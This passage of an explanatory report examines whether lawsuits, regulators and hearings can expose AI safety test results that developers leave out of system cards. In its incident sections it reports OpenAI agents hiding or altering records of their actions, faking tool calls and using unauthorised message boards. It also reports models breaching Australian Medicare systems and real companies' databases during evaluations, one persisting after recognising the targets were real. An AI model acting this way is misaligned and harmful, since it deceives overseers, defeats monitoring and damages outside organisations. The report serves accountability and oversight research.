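The case was about charity and money, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers kept most talk of AI's dangers away from the jury. She would not let Musk's lawyer tell jurors that "we could all die" because of AI, as Delouya, Gold and Maruf (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week*. She also limited what an expert could say about extinction risk, according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned 'charity' mission*. OpenAI had tried to exclude Stuart Russell, a prominent AI professor, and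 argued that worries about an AI race at the expense of safety were irrelevant, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. That position is reasonable in a dispute over a charity, but it left little room for evidence about any model's test results.

Safety reviews came up because Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman was untrustworthy. On May 6 the court heard a video deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She testified that Altman had once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal board that reviewed models before release. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*.

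Murati's testimony is better evidence than most press accounts of safety reviews. She spoke under oath, gave her name and took part in the conversation, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo was repeating what colleagues had told him about the GPT-4 trial in India. But her answer establishes only what she believed, not whether the model skipped the board or what the lawyers had said. Outsiders may never learn what the lawyers said, because a company can usually keep its legal advice secret. Murati left OpenAI in 2024, so the conversation was at least 16 months old when the public heard about it.

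Former board members and an employee said they had raised concerns about OpenAI's safety processes, according to Courthouse News. Helen Toner, one of the board members, said in her deposition that the nonprofit mission was "deeply related" to safety. Such testimony shows how people regarded the company's leaders, but not what a test found.

The judge ruled on exhibits one at a time. According to Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI's biggest breakup*, she admitted a photograph of a joke trophy that colleagues had given an intern after Musk called him a "jackass" for challenging him over AI safety. No unpublished evaluation result is known to have come out at the trial.

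The jury rejected Musk's claims, as Tabios (2026) reported on May 19 in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Jurors could reach that verdict without deciding whether Altman had misled Murati, so her sworn account remains untested.

Testimony from one case can also help plaintiffs in another. Days after the verdict, OpenAI had to hand over three executives' depositions from the Musk case to authors and news organisations suing it over copyright, according to *OpenAI Must Produce Musk Case Depos In NY Copyright MDL* (Weld, 2026). The order gives more lawyers access to the testimony but does not by itself make it public.

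### The Raine family, Florida and GPT-4o's testing

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' suit against OpenAI is the best known of many by relatives of ChatGPT users, who blame, among other things, how quickly the company tested GPT-4o. By June 2026 OpenAI faced at least 18 related suits in a coordinated California proceeding, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026). In complaints from November 2025, plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. They also alleged that Sam Altman had learned Google would present a new model on May 14, 2024, and ordered GPT-4o's release for May 13.

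On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI, and it also named Altman as a defendant. The 83-page complaint has ten counts, including negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT as*. The state repeats the one-week claim and alleges that Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who wanted more time, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*.

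The table separates what plaintiffs allege from the evidence that is public.

| Claim | Who makes it | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tested GPT-4o for one week | Families and Florida | An unnamed OpenAI representative agreed in 2024 |
| The schedule made proper testing impossible | Florida | Disputed: the same representative said a week was enough |
| Altman overruled staff who wanted more time | Florida | No document or testimony known |
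| OpenAI gave its "superalignment" safety team 1–2% of its computing power after promising 20% | Florida | Researchers' statements that Florida cites |
| Altman wrongly said lawyers had cleared a model to skip a safety board | Murati | Sworn testimony in Musk v. OpenAI |

Many complaints repeat the one-week claim from the Washington Post's July 2024 article, but they do not confirm it independently. Florida and the families also quote OpenAI's preparedness team as admitting that the process was "squeezed", a word that almost certainly comes from the team's unnamed representative in the same article.

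Florida built much of the rest of its complaint from public material too. It drew on The New Yorker's investigation of Altman and testimony from the Musk trial, according to LBC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over AI safety*. Tom's Hardware adds that the state's record against Altman includes Brockman's diary and former board member Tasha McCauley's testimony about a "toxic culture of lying". Public testimony from a failed lawsuit can therefore be useful in a later one, but Florida's suit is not a second source for what the Musk witnesses said.

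The claim about superalignment, a team that OpenAI set up to control AI smarter than humans, concerns a different kind of omission. If true, it would mean that OpenAI broke a public promise about resources, not that a system card left out a test result.

The families and Florida have had little chance to prove any of this. OpenAI moved Florida's suit to federal court on July 2, and a federal judge sent it back to state court about two and a half months later, in September, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026). Florida then asked the state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. Attorney General James Uthmeier cited OpenAI's disclosures about the Hugging Face attack and Altman's own calls to slow down, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026).

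Other cases have also moved slowly. In April 2026 a federal judge let a suit over a murder-suicide proceed, ruling only that it did not duplicate a similar case in state court (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, 2026). In late November OpenAI was still asking a court to dismiss suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026).

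Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. They share the same counsel and their complaints contain long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), so the suits don't represent eight separate investigations. A subpoena that 42 attorneys general sent in June could yield more information. It covers subjects such as advertising, minors, the models' tendency to flatter users and company policies, according to *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026). That would include tests of flattery, but probably not tests of whether models help with biological weapons, unless the states read "company policies" broadly.

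More than two and a half years after GPT-4o's release, none of these suits is known to have produced a test result that the model's system card left out.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Companies can use discovery too. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* that in autumn 2025, as part of its fight with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. One was the Midas Project, whose founder, Tyler Johnston, said that OpenAI's representatives came to his home.

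Johnston said OpenAI wanted every document and text message about its restructuring into a for-profit company, and details of The Midas Project's contacts with former employees, congressional offices and potential investors. The Decoder also lists journalists and other civil society groups among those contacts. The Midas Project was not a party to the lawsuit.

OpenAI suspected that Musk was funding its critics, and a defendant may legitimately try to find out whether its opponent is behind a public campaign. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the Midas Project's appearance around the time of Musk's suit raised "transparency questions". Johnston replied that the group was 19 months old, had never taken money from Musk and would have said so if asked. Finding out who funded the group also doesn't require a record of every conversation with former employees.

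That demand could make it harder to detect omissions. Former staff talk to watchdogs partly because a small nonprofit seems less likely to expose them than a public filing. A source who knows the company can demand the nonprofit's messages has a good reason to stay quiet, even if a judge later narrows the demand. The harm to the nonprofit can also continue after the case ends. Johnston said insurance brokers refused to cover his organisation after news coverage of the subpoena, Landymore reported. The Midas Project nevertheless kept publishing, and made its SB 53 allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex a few months later.

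### Questions from Congress

A company can ignore a letter from a member of Congress, although it may lose goodwill. A full answer to Senator Warren and Representative Trahan's August 2024 letter on whistleblower protections would have shown whether staff were free to report withheld results, but would not have revealed any such results.

Two years later, Representative Greg Casar of Texas asked OpenAI for its internal logs of the Hugging Face attack by August 24, 2026. *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that OpenAI provided some of them a week late. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI had let researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate the attack on site, but Casar objected that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release".

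Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened a formal investigation on September 9. Senate committees can issue subpoenas, but Hawley started with a letter of 16 questions, requesting answers and documents by October 1. One question concerned every incident since OpenAI's founding in which its agents had compromised test environments or outside systems.

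Hawley's questions concern gaps in the public record. METR's researchers looked mainly at July 7 to 13 and did not determine when OpenAI first knew what the agents were doing, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). The agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. Hawley also complained that the investigators could not query the internal model behind 95% of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" about it.

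OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans responded that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). No written answer to the 16 questions is publicly known, so the probe has added nothing to the public record of the attack. METR's report had made the scale of the attack public two weeks before Hawley wrote.

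No system card would have contained these records. OpenAI said the attack was driven mainly by an internal research model it did not intend to release, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*.

Even complete logs might not show what happened. The agents looked for ways to change or hide the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained faked tool calls, which made it look as if an agent had run a different command. METR called the faking small-scale. Still, anyone who obtains a test log under subpoena may now have to ask whether the company or the model altered it.

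### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has more power than a senator writing a letter because it can issue civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena that it can ask a court to enforce. On September 30 it confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies that had begun in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In mid-October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

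The FTC looks for unfair or deceptive conduct, so a misleading statement about safety could itself be the violation. That gives the agency a better reason to compare a system card with the underlying test records than a court has in most injury cases. The FTC also plans to subpoena third parties. If they include outside evaluators, it could see material that confidentiality agreements keep from readers, such as the early draft of the gpt-oss paper that OpenAI asked METR not to mention.

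The FTC generally keeps what it collects confidential. It has released no test records from its inquiry so far, and if it closes the case without action, readers may never learn what the documents contained.

### The European Commission

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to request technical documentation from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first requests for information within the month.

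The European Commission sent one set of requests for information about safety, security, post-release monitoring and independent external evaluations. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). The Commission did not name the recipients, as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) also reported. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that the recipients included some developers of the most advanced models.

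It is unclear whether the companies had to reply. Mondaq describes the AI Office's requests as legally binding, but adds that for some AI systems the office can issue either a formal decision or a "simple" request, which a company may decline to answer. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the first requests to model developers were titled "Simple request for information". If the same distinction applies to those requests, developers could have declined to answer, though a misleading reply could still have led to a fine. The two accounts also give different dates for the requests, August 24 and August 29.

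No answer has become public. The Commission's power to test a model itself is more promising for detecting omissions, because the Commission doesn't have to rely on a developer's answers if it finds them insufficient. The requests could be a first step towards such testing.

### The Australian hearing

Australia's parliamentary inquiry received the most direct public answer, although it could not get Altman to appear. He sent Kwon to a hearing in Sydney on October 6, 2026. Kwon apologised for an unreleased model's breach of Australian government websites during an evaluation. "Our response here was not good enough," Kwon said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*.

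On June 18 the model accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system, while searching for answers. OpenAI discovered this in August but told the government only on September 10, 12 weeks after the breach, in an email to a publicly available address. Kwon answered questions publicly nearly four weeks after that. OpenAI said that the model had accessed no personal health records.

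Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches and would monitor new models more closely during training. He also acknowledged that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI itself had found the breach while reviewing training incidents after the Hugging Face attack, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public in late September. The breach involved no model release or system card, so the delay can't be measured from a release, and the hearing produced no evaluation score.

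### What can still come out of the lawsuits

| Route | What became public about testing | When | Missing test result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk v. OpenAI | Sworn testimony about a safety board | At least 16 months after the conversation | None known |
| Raine and related suits | Allegations of a one-week schedule | More than a year after GPT-4o's release | None known |
| Florida v. OpenAI | The same allegations, with a claim that Altman overruled staff | About two years after release | None known |
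| Letters from Congress and Hawley's probe | Complaints about redactions and late, partial logs | Weeks after the attack; no release | None known |
| FTC inquiry | Nothing | – | None known |
| European requests | Only the subjects of the requests | – | None known |
| Australian hearing | OpenAI's account of a breach during an evaluation | Nearly 16 weeks after the breach; no release | None known |

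Compelled answers are valuable because a witness who lies risks prosecution and a company that destroys evidence risks sanctions. Neither threat applies to a spokesperson answering a reporter. But lawyers ask for what will win their case. In the Raine suit, they need to show how ChatGPT contributed to a death, so they have little use for a cyberattack score, even if the system card badly misreported it.

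California's suit of November 2026 is more promising, because one of its claims is that OpenAI misled the public about monitoring and secure testing. To prove that, the state's lawyers would need the records behind OpenAI's assurances. The lawyers could attach those records to motions long before a trial, and a judge would then have to decide what to seal.

OpenAI may prefer to settle such cases. Florida is asking for up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. In a similar case against Meta, a New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, for a total penalty of $375 million. The same number of violations in Florida would allow a penalty of $750 million, far more than the $1 million per violation under SB 53. Bernard and Hendrix note that Meta settled with state attorneys general in August. A settlement need not keep the records secret, since states can require publication as a condition,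 as they did with the tobacco companies in 1998.

A lawsuit that takes years can still uncover a result if the company has kept it. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted text of published safety documents for five years, longer than Musk's suit took to reach a verdict. The rule covers a score that the developer blacked out, but not a test that it never mentioned.

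## Omissions that outsiders cannot detect

A court can make a company hand over a test result, but only if someone knows enough to ask for it. Outsiders can find leads in older model cards, public promises, archived pages and accounts from employees. Some omissions leave no such leads, so even a careful reader will miss them.

### Five kinds of omission with no reference point

Tern, the imaginary developer, could omit any of these from its card for Tern 4, and readers would have nothing to compare the card with.

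- A test that it ran once and never named. Two researchers spend a weekend checking whether Tern 4 can imitate a person's relatives well enough to get money out of him. It often can. The test isn't in Tern's framework or any earlier card, and nobody at Tern mentions it in public.
- Runs that it discarded. Tern puts the model through its 40 hacking exercises five times. The model solves between 12 and 31, and Tern publishes the 12. The figure is true, and an outsider who reran the exercises might well get something close to it.
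- Results for a model that stays inside the company. Tern uses a stronger model only for its own research and publishes no card, because nobody outside can buy it.
- Results that it withholds as trade secrets or as dangerous information. SB 53 makes a developer describe what it blacks out of a published document, but a developer that never mentions a test has nothing to black out.
- A test that it never ran because the answer might have been unwelcome. No score exists, so a subpoena for test records would not produce one. At best it might turn up an email explaining the decision.

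Companies have commercial reasons to skip tests for risks. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), they publish capability scores because these help sell the product, while reporting risks could expose them to lawsuits from customers harmed by those risks. The index found that only four of 13 companies both tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Holden Karnofsky describes pressure on Anthropic to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities. That pressure could also discourage testing, since the easiest way to avoid finding that a model has crossed a threshold is not to measure too closely. Neither source shows that a company skipped a test for these reasons.

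Discarded runs are harder to judge because many are discarded for innocent reasons, such as a crashed server or a badly written question. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* analyses a seller whose tests occasionally give inconclusive results. The seller announces good results and keeps quiet about bad ones, and buyers can't tell whether his silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. Similarly, when a developer leaves out a bad run, outsiders can't tell it from a broken one.

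### What silence should tell a reader

Economists have studied a seller's silence since the early 1980s. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything he conceals is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. Sanford Grossman published a similar argument about product quality the same year.

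*Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford slides by Smith, illustrates the argument with students' grades. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students with at least 3.8 report theirs. An employer will assume a silent student averages about 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by reporting. The average among silent students then falls to 2.45, more students report, and the process continues until nobody gains by staying silent.

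Milgrom attaches two conditions to this argument, known as unravelling. Communication must cost nothing, and the buyer must be able to detect any withholding. System cards usually fail the second condition because readers don't know which tests a developer ran, whereas an employer knows that every student has an average. If both conditions held, readers could treat every missing score as a bad one, and developers would publish everything to avoid the suspicion.

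The first condition fails when a result is a trade secret. Smith's slides set out a model, based on a 1983 paper by Verrecchia, in which disclosure has a fixed cost. Suppose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, higher scores are better, and publishing costs a company 10 points. A company at the threshold score T does equally well by publishing, which leaves it with T − 10, or by staying silent, which earns it the average score of silent companies, T/2. So T is 20, and only companies scoring below that stay silent. If publishing costs 40 points, T is 80, and four in five companies stay silent, including many with respectable scores. Silence is therefore less suspicious when publishing would reveal a valuable trade secret than when a company could have published at no cost.

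Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that is not a trade secret. One of his answers, as Smith presents it, drops the assumption that outsiders know the manager has information. A manager who has no information can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and appear to have no information.

A short calculation applies this to missing evaluations. Let p be the chance that a developer ran a particular test and q the chance that the result is bad, and assume that developers always publish good results. A reader then meets silence in two situations. Either the developer ran the test and got a bad result, which has probability pq, or it never ran the test, which has probability 1 − p. The chance that silence hides a bad result is therefore

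pq / (pq + 1 − p)

The table shows 100 developers when one test in five gives a bad result (q = 0.2).

| Chance the developer ran the test (p) | Silent developers | Hiding a bad result | Chance that silence hides a bad result | Chance that a silent developer's model is bad, tested or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 28 | 18 | 64% | 71% |
| 60% | 52 | 12 | 23% | 38% |
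| 30% | 76 | 6 | 8% | 26% |

A critic who accuses a silent developer of hiding a bad result will be right about two times in three at p = 90%, but less than one time in ten at p = 30%.

The last column also counts developers that never ran the test but whose models would have done badly, so it matters more to someone deciding whether to use the model. When p is 30%, silence raises the chance of a bad model only from 20% to 26%, so a reader learns very little from it. The column assumes that developers have no idea what the result will be when they decide whether to test. If they skip tests they expect to go badly, silence is a worse sign than the table suggests, even though no hidden score exists.

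Developers also leave out good results, to save space or because a test has become too easy. If they omit three in ten good results, the 64% in the second row falls to about 36%. The innocent omissions found in earlier comparisons therefore make it harder to infer that a missing result was left out because it was bad.

The reader has to estimate p, with help from the reference points. If a test appeared in the previous card, or the developer promised it in a safety framework, p is high and leaving it out is suspicious. For the weekend experiment at Tern, p is so low that a reader wouldn't think to ask about it. A developer whose framework names no particular tests keeps p low for all of them and attracts less suspicion than a developer that makes specific promises and misses one.

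Companies disclose more than the theory predicts. Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, probably because they care about more than the next day's share price. A reputation for candour has value, and late disclosure can lead to lawsuits. OpenAI, for example, reported its inadequate monitoring in the GPT-5.3-Codex card, though it could have left this out.

Readers may be less suspicious than the theory assumes. In an experiment, *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2024) found that choosing which evidence to show was often a greater distortion than withholding it, and that some participants partly ignored that the other side had selected what to show. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) cites similar evidence from food labels. When labelling is voluntary, makers of healthier products disclose and the others often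 don't. Mandatory labels shift demand because they make the bad attributes visible.

### What a complete register showed in medicine

Medicine has a rare set of records that lets people count what the published literature leaves out. Drug companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use in an application to sell a drug. They specify their methods in advance, then submit the results and raw data. The FDA's statisticians run their own analyses on the data.

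Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared these files with journal articles for 12 antidepressants. The files covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published, in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's judgement | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
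| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The journals published 51 trials, and 48 of them (94%) appeared positive. The FDA counted 51% of the trials in its data as positive. The drugs beat placebo when the researchers pooled the trials, but the benefit looked about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA data (an effect size of 0.41 instead of 0.31).

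The 23 unpublished trials fit Milgrom's argument well. The register shows that each trial took place, which corresponds to the p = 100% row of the earlier table, and 22 of the 23 had results that were not positive. Few doctors could have drawn that conclusion at the time, because the records were hard to get. For the eight older drugs, Turner et al. relied on paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

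The 11 trials in the fourth column are the closest parallel to a system card that looks complete. In each, the main result the company had chosen in advance was not statistically significant, and the article highlighted a different, positive result. Nine of the articles left out the original main result. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, which extends the set to 105 trials, concludes that nobody without access to the FDA's reviews could have recognised such trials as negative. Turner and colleagues wrote that many statistical tests for selective reporting existed but that none could reliably detect it or rule it out.

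Turner and colleagues excluded articles that covered several trials at once, so some of the 23 trials they counted as unpublished had probably appeared in print in some form. They also couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the results or journals had rejected them.

Transparency later improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer drugs with 30 trials. The share of trials without a positive result that companies reported faithfully rose from 11% to 47%, though the 11% is slightly higher than the 2008 counts imply. The exaggeration of the drugs' benefit halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. Between the two studies, new rules required companies to register trials publicly and report their results. The rules are a plausible cause of the improvement, but the newer trials were also about three times as large, and with only 30 of them, a single drug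 can account for much of the total. For example, both positive trials of vilazodone appeared in journals, while five negative ones went unpublished.

These figures don't measure how often AI developers hide results. Drug trials are large, named and few, whereas a developer can run an evaluation thousands of times in a day. The study is useful here because it shows that the gap could be measured by comparing publications with a list that the companies could not edit.

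### Why the hidden total can't be estimated from the cases found

It may seem possible to estimate the number of hidden omissions from the overlap between those that several methods find independently. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. They catch ten fish in a lake, tag and release them, and later catch eight, four of which have tags. Since half the second catch is tagged, the ten tagged fish are probably about half the population, so the lake holds about 20.

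The method works only under two conditions, and alleged omissions in system cards meet neither. The first is that the two catches are independent, but the people who look for missing results read each other's work. Trackers share evidence, reporters follow watchdogs, and lawsuits against OpenAI repeat one newspaper's account of GPT-4o's testing. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If seven of the eight fish in the second catch had tags, the estimate for the whole lake would be only 11 or 12 fish.

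Capture-recapture, a method used to estimate fish populations, assumes that every fish has some chance of being caught. A discarded run, or a test that nobody outside the developer has heard of, has almost no chance of being found unless an insider discloses it. Applied to omissions, the method would therefore estimate only how many discoverable ones remain undiscovered.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

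A recent example came from Anthropic, which searched its own files. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. The earliest incidents dated from April, so at least three months passed before the public learned of them.

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises in an environment supplied by Irregular, an outside security firm. Anthropic told them in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

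In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the third exercise, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

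Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the review in July. If so, no card that Anthropic issued before July 24, when it identified the incidents, could have reported them. That includes the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which came out after the first breach. Simula analysed that card to assess how transparent and verifiable it was, not to test the models, and did not mention a breach in the findings it highlighted.

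Outsiders had very little evidence of the incidents. Anyone who found the malicious package before the library's security systems removed it would have seen only malware from an unknown account. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions when Anthropic contacted them, and it had not yet reached the third. Anthropic says that safeguards on the released models would have blocked the behaviour, so rerunning the exercises on them would not have revealed it either. Employees could not have leaked the incidents because nobody had noticed them.

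The incidents were recorded in 141,006 transcripts, but Anthropic found them late because nobody had searched the transcripts for this purpose. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to start looking two days later, on July 23, and it found all three incidents by the next day.

Opus 4.7 persisted in all four runs, which is important evidence about how it behaves under pressure. Readers of its card could not have known this, even though it was not a withheld result. Anthropic does not say in the disclosure whether any card included scores from the affected runs. Press coverage added little independent confirmation, since Fortune (2026) attributed the findings to Anthropic's post in its report the next day.

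Anthropic suggested that newer models may respond better, because only the most recent of the three stopped, but cautioned that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. Outsiders can't test this on a research model that isn't for sale. Anthropic said it was discussing a review in which METR would have access to all the transcripts. It also said it would release one lightly redacted transcript and hold back the others for now to protect the affected organisations.

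### Ways to create a reference point

Three measures would give outsiders something to compare a card with. A developer could register each planned test before running it, recording the version, the number of runs and the score that would cause concern. It could publish with the card a complete list of the tests it ran on the model, including those whose scores it withholds. It could also let outside auditors read the logs.

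| Omission | Advance register | Complete list of tests run | Auditor with log access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test run once and never named | Missed if the test was improvised | Visible | Visible |
| Discarded runs | Visible if the register fixes the number of runs | Visible only if the list counts runs | Visible |
| Model used only internally | Visible only if the rules cover such models | Same | Visible if the auditor's remit covers such models |
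| Result withheld as secret or dangerous | Existence visible, score not | Existence visible, score not | Visible to the auditor, perhaps not to the public |
| Test never run | Visible if the developer had registered it | Visible only against a promise or a rival's list | No score to find |

The complete list of tests is the easiest measure and would remove most of the uncertainty about p. But the developer writes the list, so it needs a check. SB 53 already forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer in California would take a legal risk if it left a biological weapons test off a list it called complete.

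A less obvious drawback of an advance register is that it may discourage testing. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2020) models a company that tests a product step by step while a more cautious decision-maker waits to approve it. When the decision-maker can see every test, the company may stop early, even though more testing could benefit both. In Herresthal's 2022 version, where the decision-maker chooses whether to withdraw a product, hidden testing can leave both sides better off under certain conditions. Similarly, an AI developer that must register every experiment may run fewer of them, and would probably drop the unwelcome tests first. Requiring certain tests would limit this problem, and developers could be allowed to leave informal experiments off the register as long as they list them afterwards.

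Only log access could have revealed the Anthropic breaches, because nobody had planned or named them. Even then, an auditor would have needed to search the logs for the right thing. Six of the 141,006 runs involved a breach, so an auditor who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of them, and would have needed to read about 45,000 for a 90% chance. Anthropic found the breaches quickly by searching for signs of internet access, but that search would have missed a different kind of misconduct.

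*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses how evaluators who work inside a developer could publish what they find. It assumes that they share their full findings privately with the developer first, and it sets out several options for the public part:

- Publish nothing. This carries the least risk and may make developers more willing to take part, but outsiders can't judge the review and the developer faces no public pressure to fix anything.
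- Announce only that a review took place. Outsiders then know about the review but not what it found.
- Publish a rating on a standard scale, which would allow comparisons between developers if the reviews were similar enough.
- Publish a report. The developer gets a limited time to point out errors and request redactions, and the evaluators keep editorial control.

Only the last option gives readers a reference point for a particular result. It also avoids the problem of METR's gpt-oss review, where OpenAI had to approve the text.

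### The developers' case against full disclosure

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives two for tests of attempts to bypass safeguards. Publishing exact prompts and reusable templates makes misuse easier, and the more of a test is public, the harder it is to show that a model did not train on it. The paper proposes publishing aggregate results and giving affected organisations and authorised reviewers controlled access to the details.

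The risk of helping attackers is a strong reason to keep test contents private but a weak reason to hide that a test took place. An entry such as "Biological weapons planning, 60 questions, run in March, score withheld" doesn't help an attacker. In a few cases the test's name alone could be sensitive, for example if it identified an unfixed flaw. A developer could report those tests confidentially to a regulator, which could publish how many there were.

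A second objection is that a full list would mislead people. Developers run trial versions of tests, find mistakes and start again, and a critic could present every abandoned attempt as a hidden failure. Drug companies could make the same objection about flawed trials, and Turner and colleagues answered that a company that doesn't publish a trial should give a convincing public reason, out of fairness to the patients who took part. That moral argument is weaker for evaluations, which rarely put volunteers at risk, but a one-line reason beside each abandoned test would still prevent most misreadings.

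The objection about commercial secrecy is harder to answer, because the list itself can reveal a company's plans. Competitors who see a test of whether a model can design computer chips learn what the company hopes to sell. Delaying publication until the product is on sale would meet much of this objection, because the information then loses its value to rivals.

The remaining objection to publishing a complete list of tests is that it puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. The developer exposes more bad results than one that publishes nothing, and readers who don't allow for selective reporting will think its models are worse. Drug companies faced less of this problem because they all had to file with the FDA before selling a drug. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their results, but not to list every test or get approval before release.
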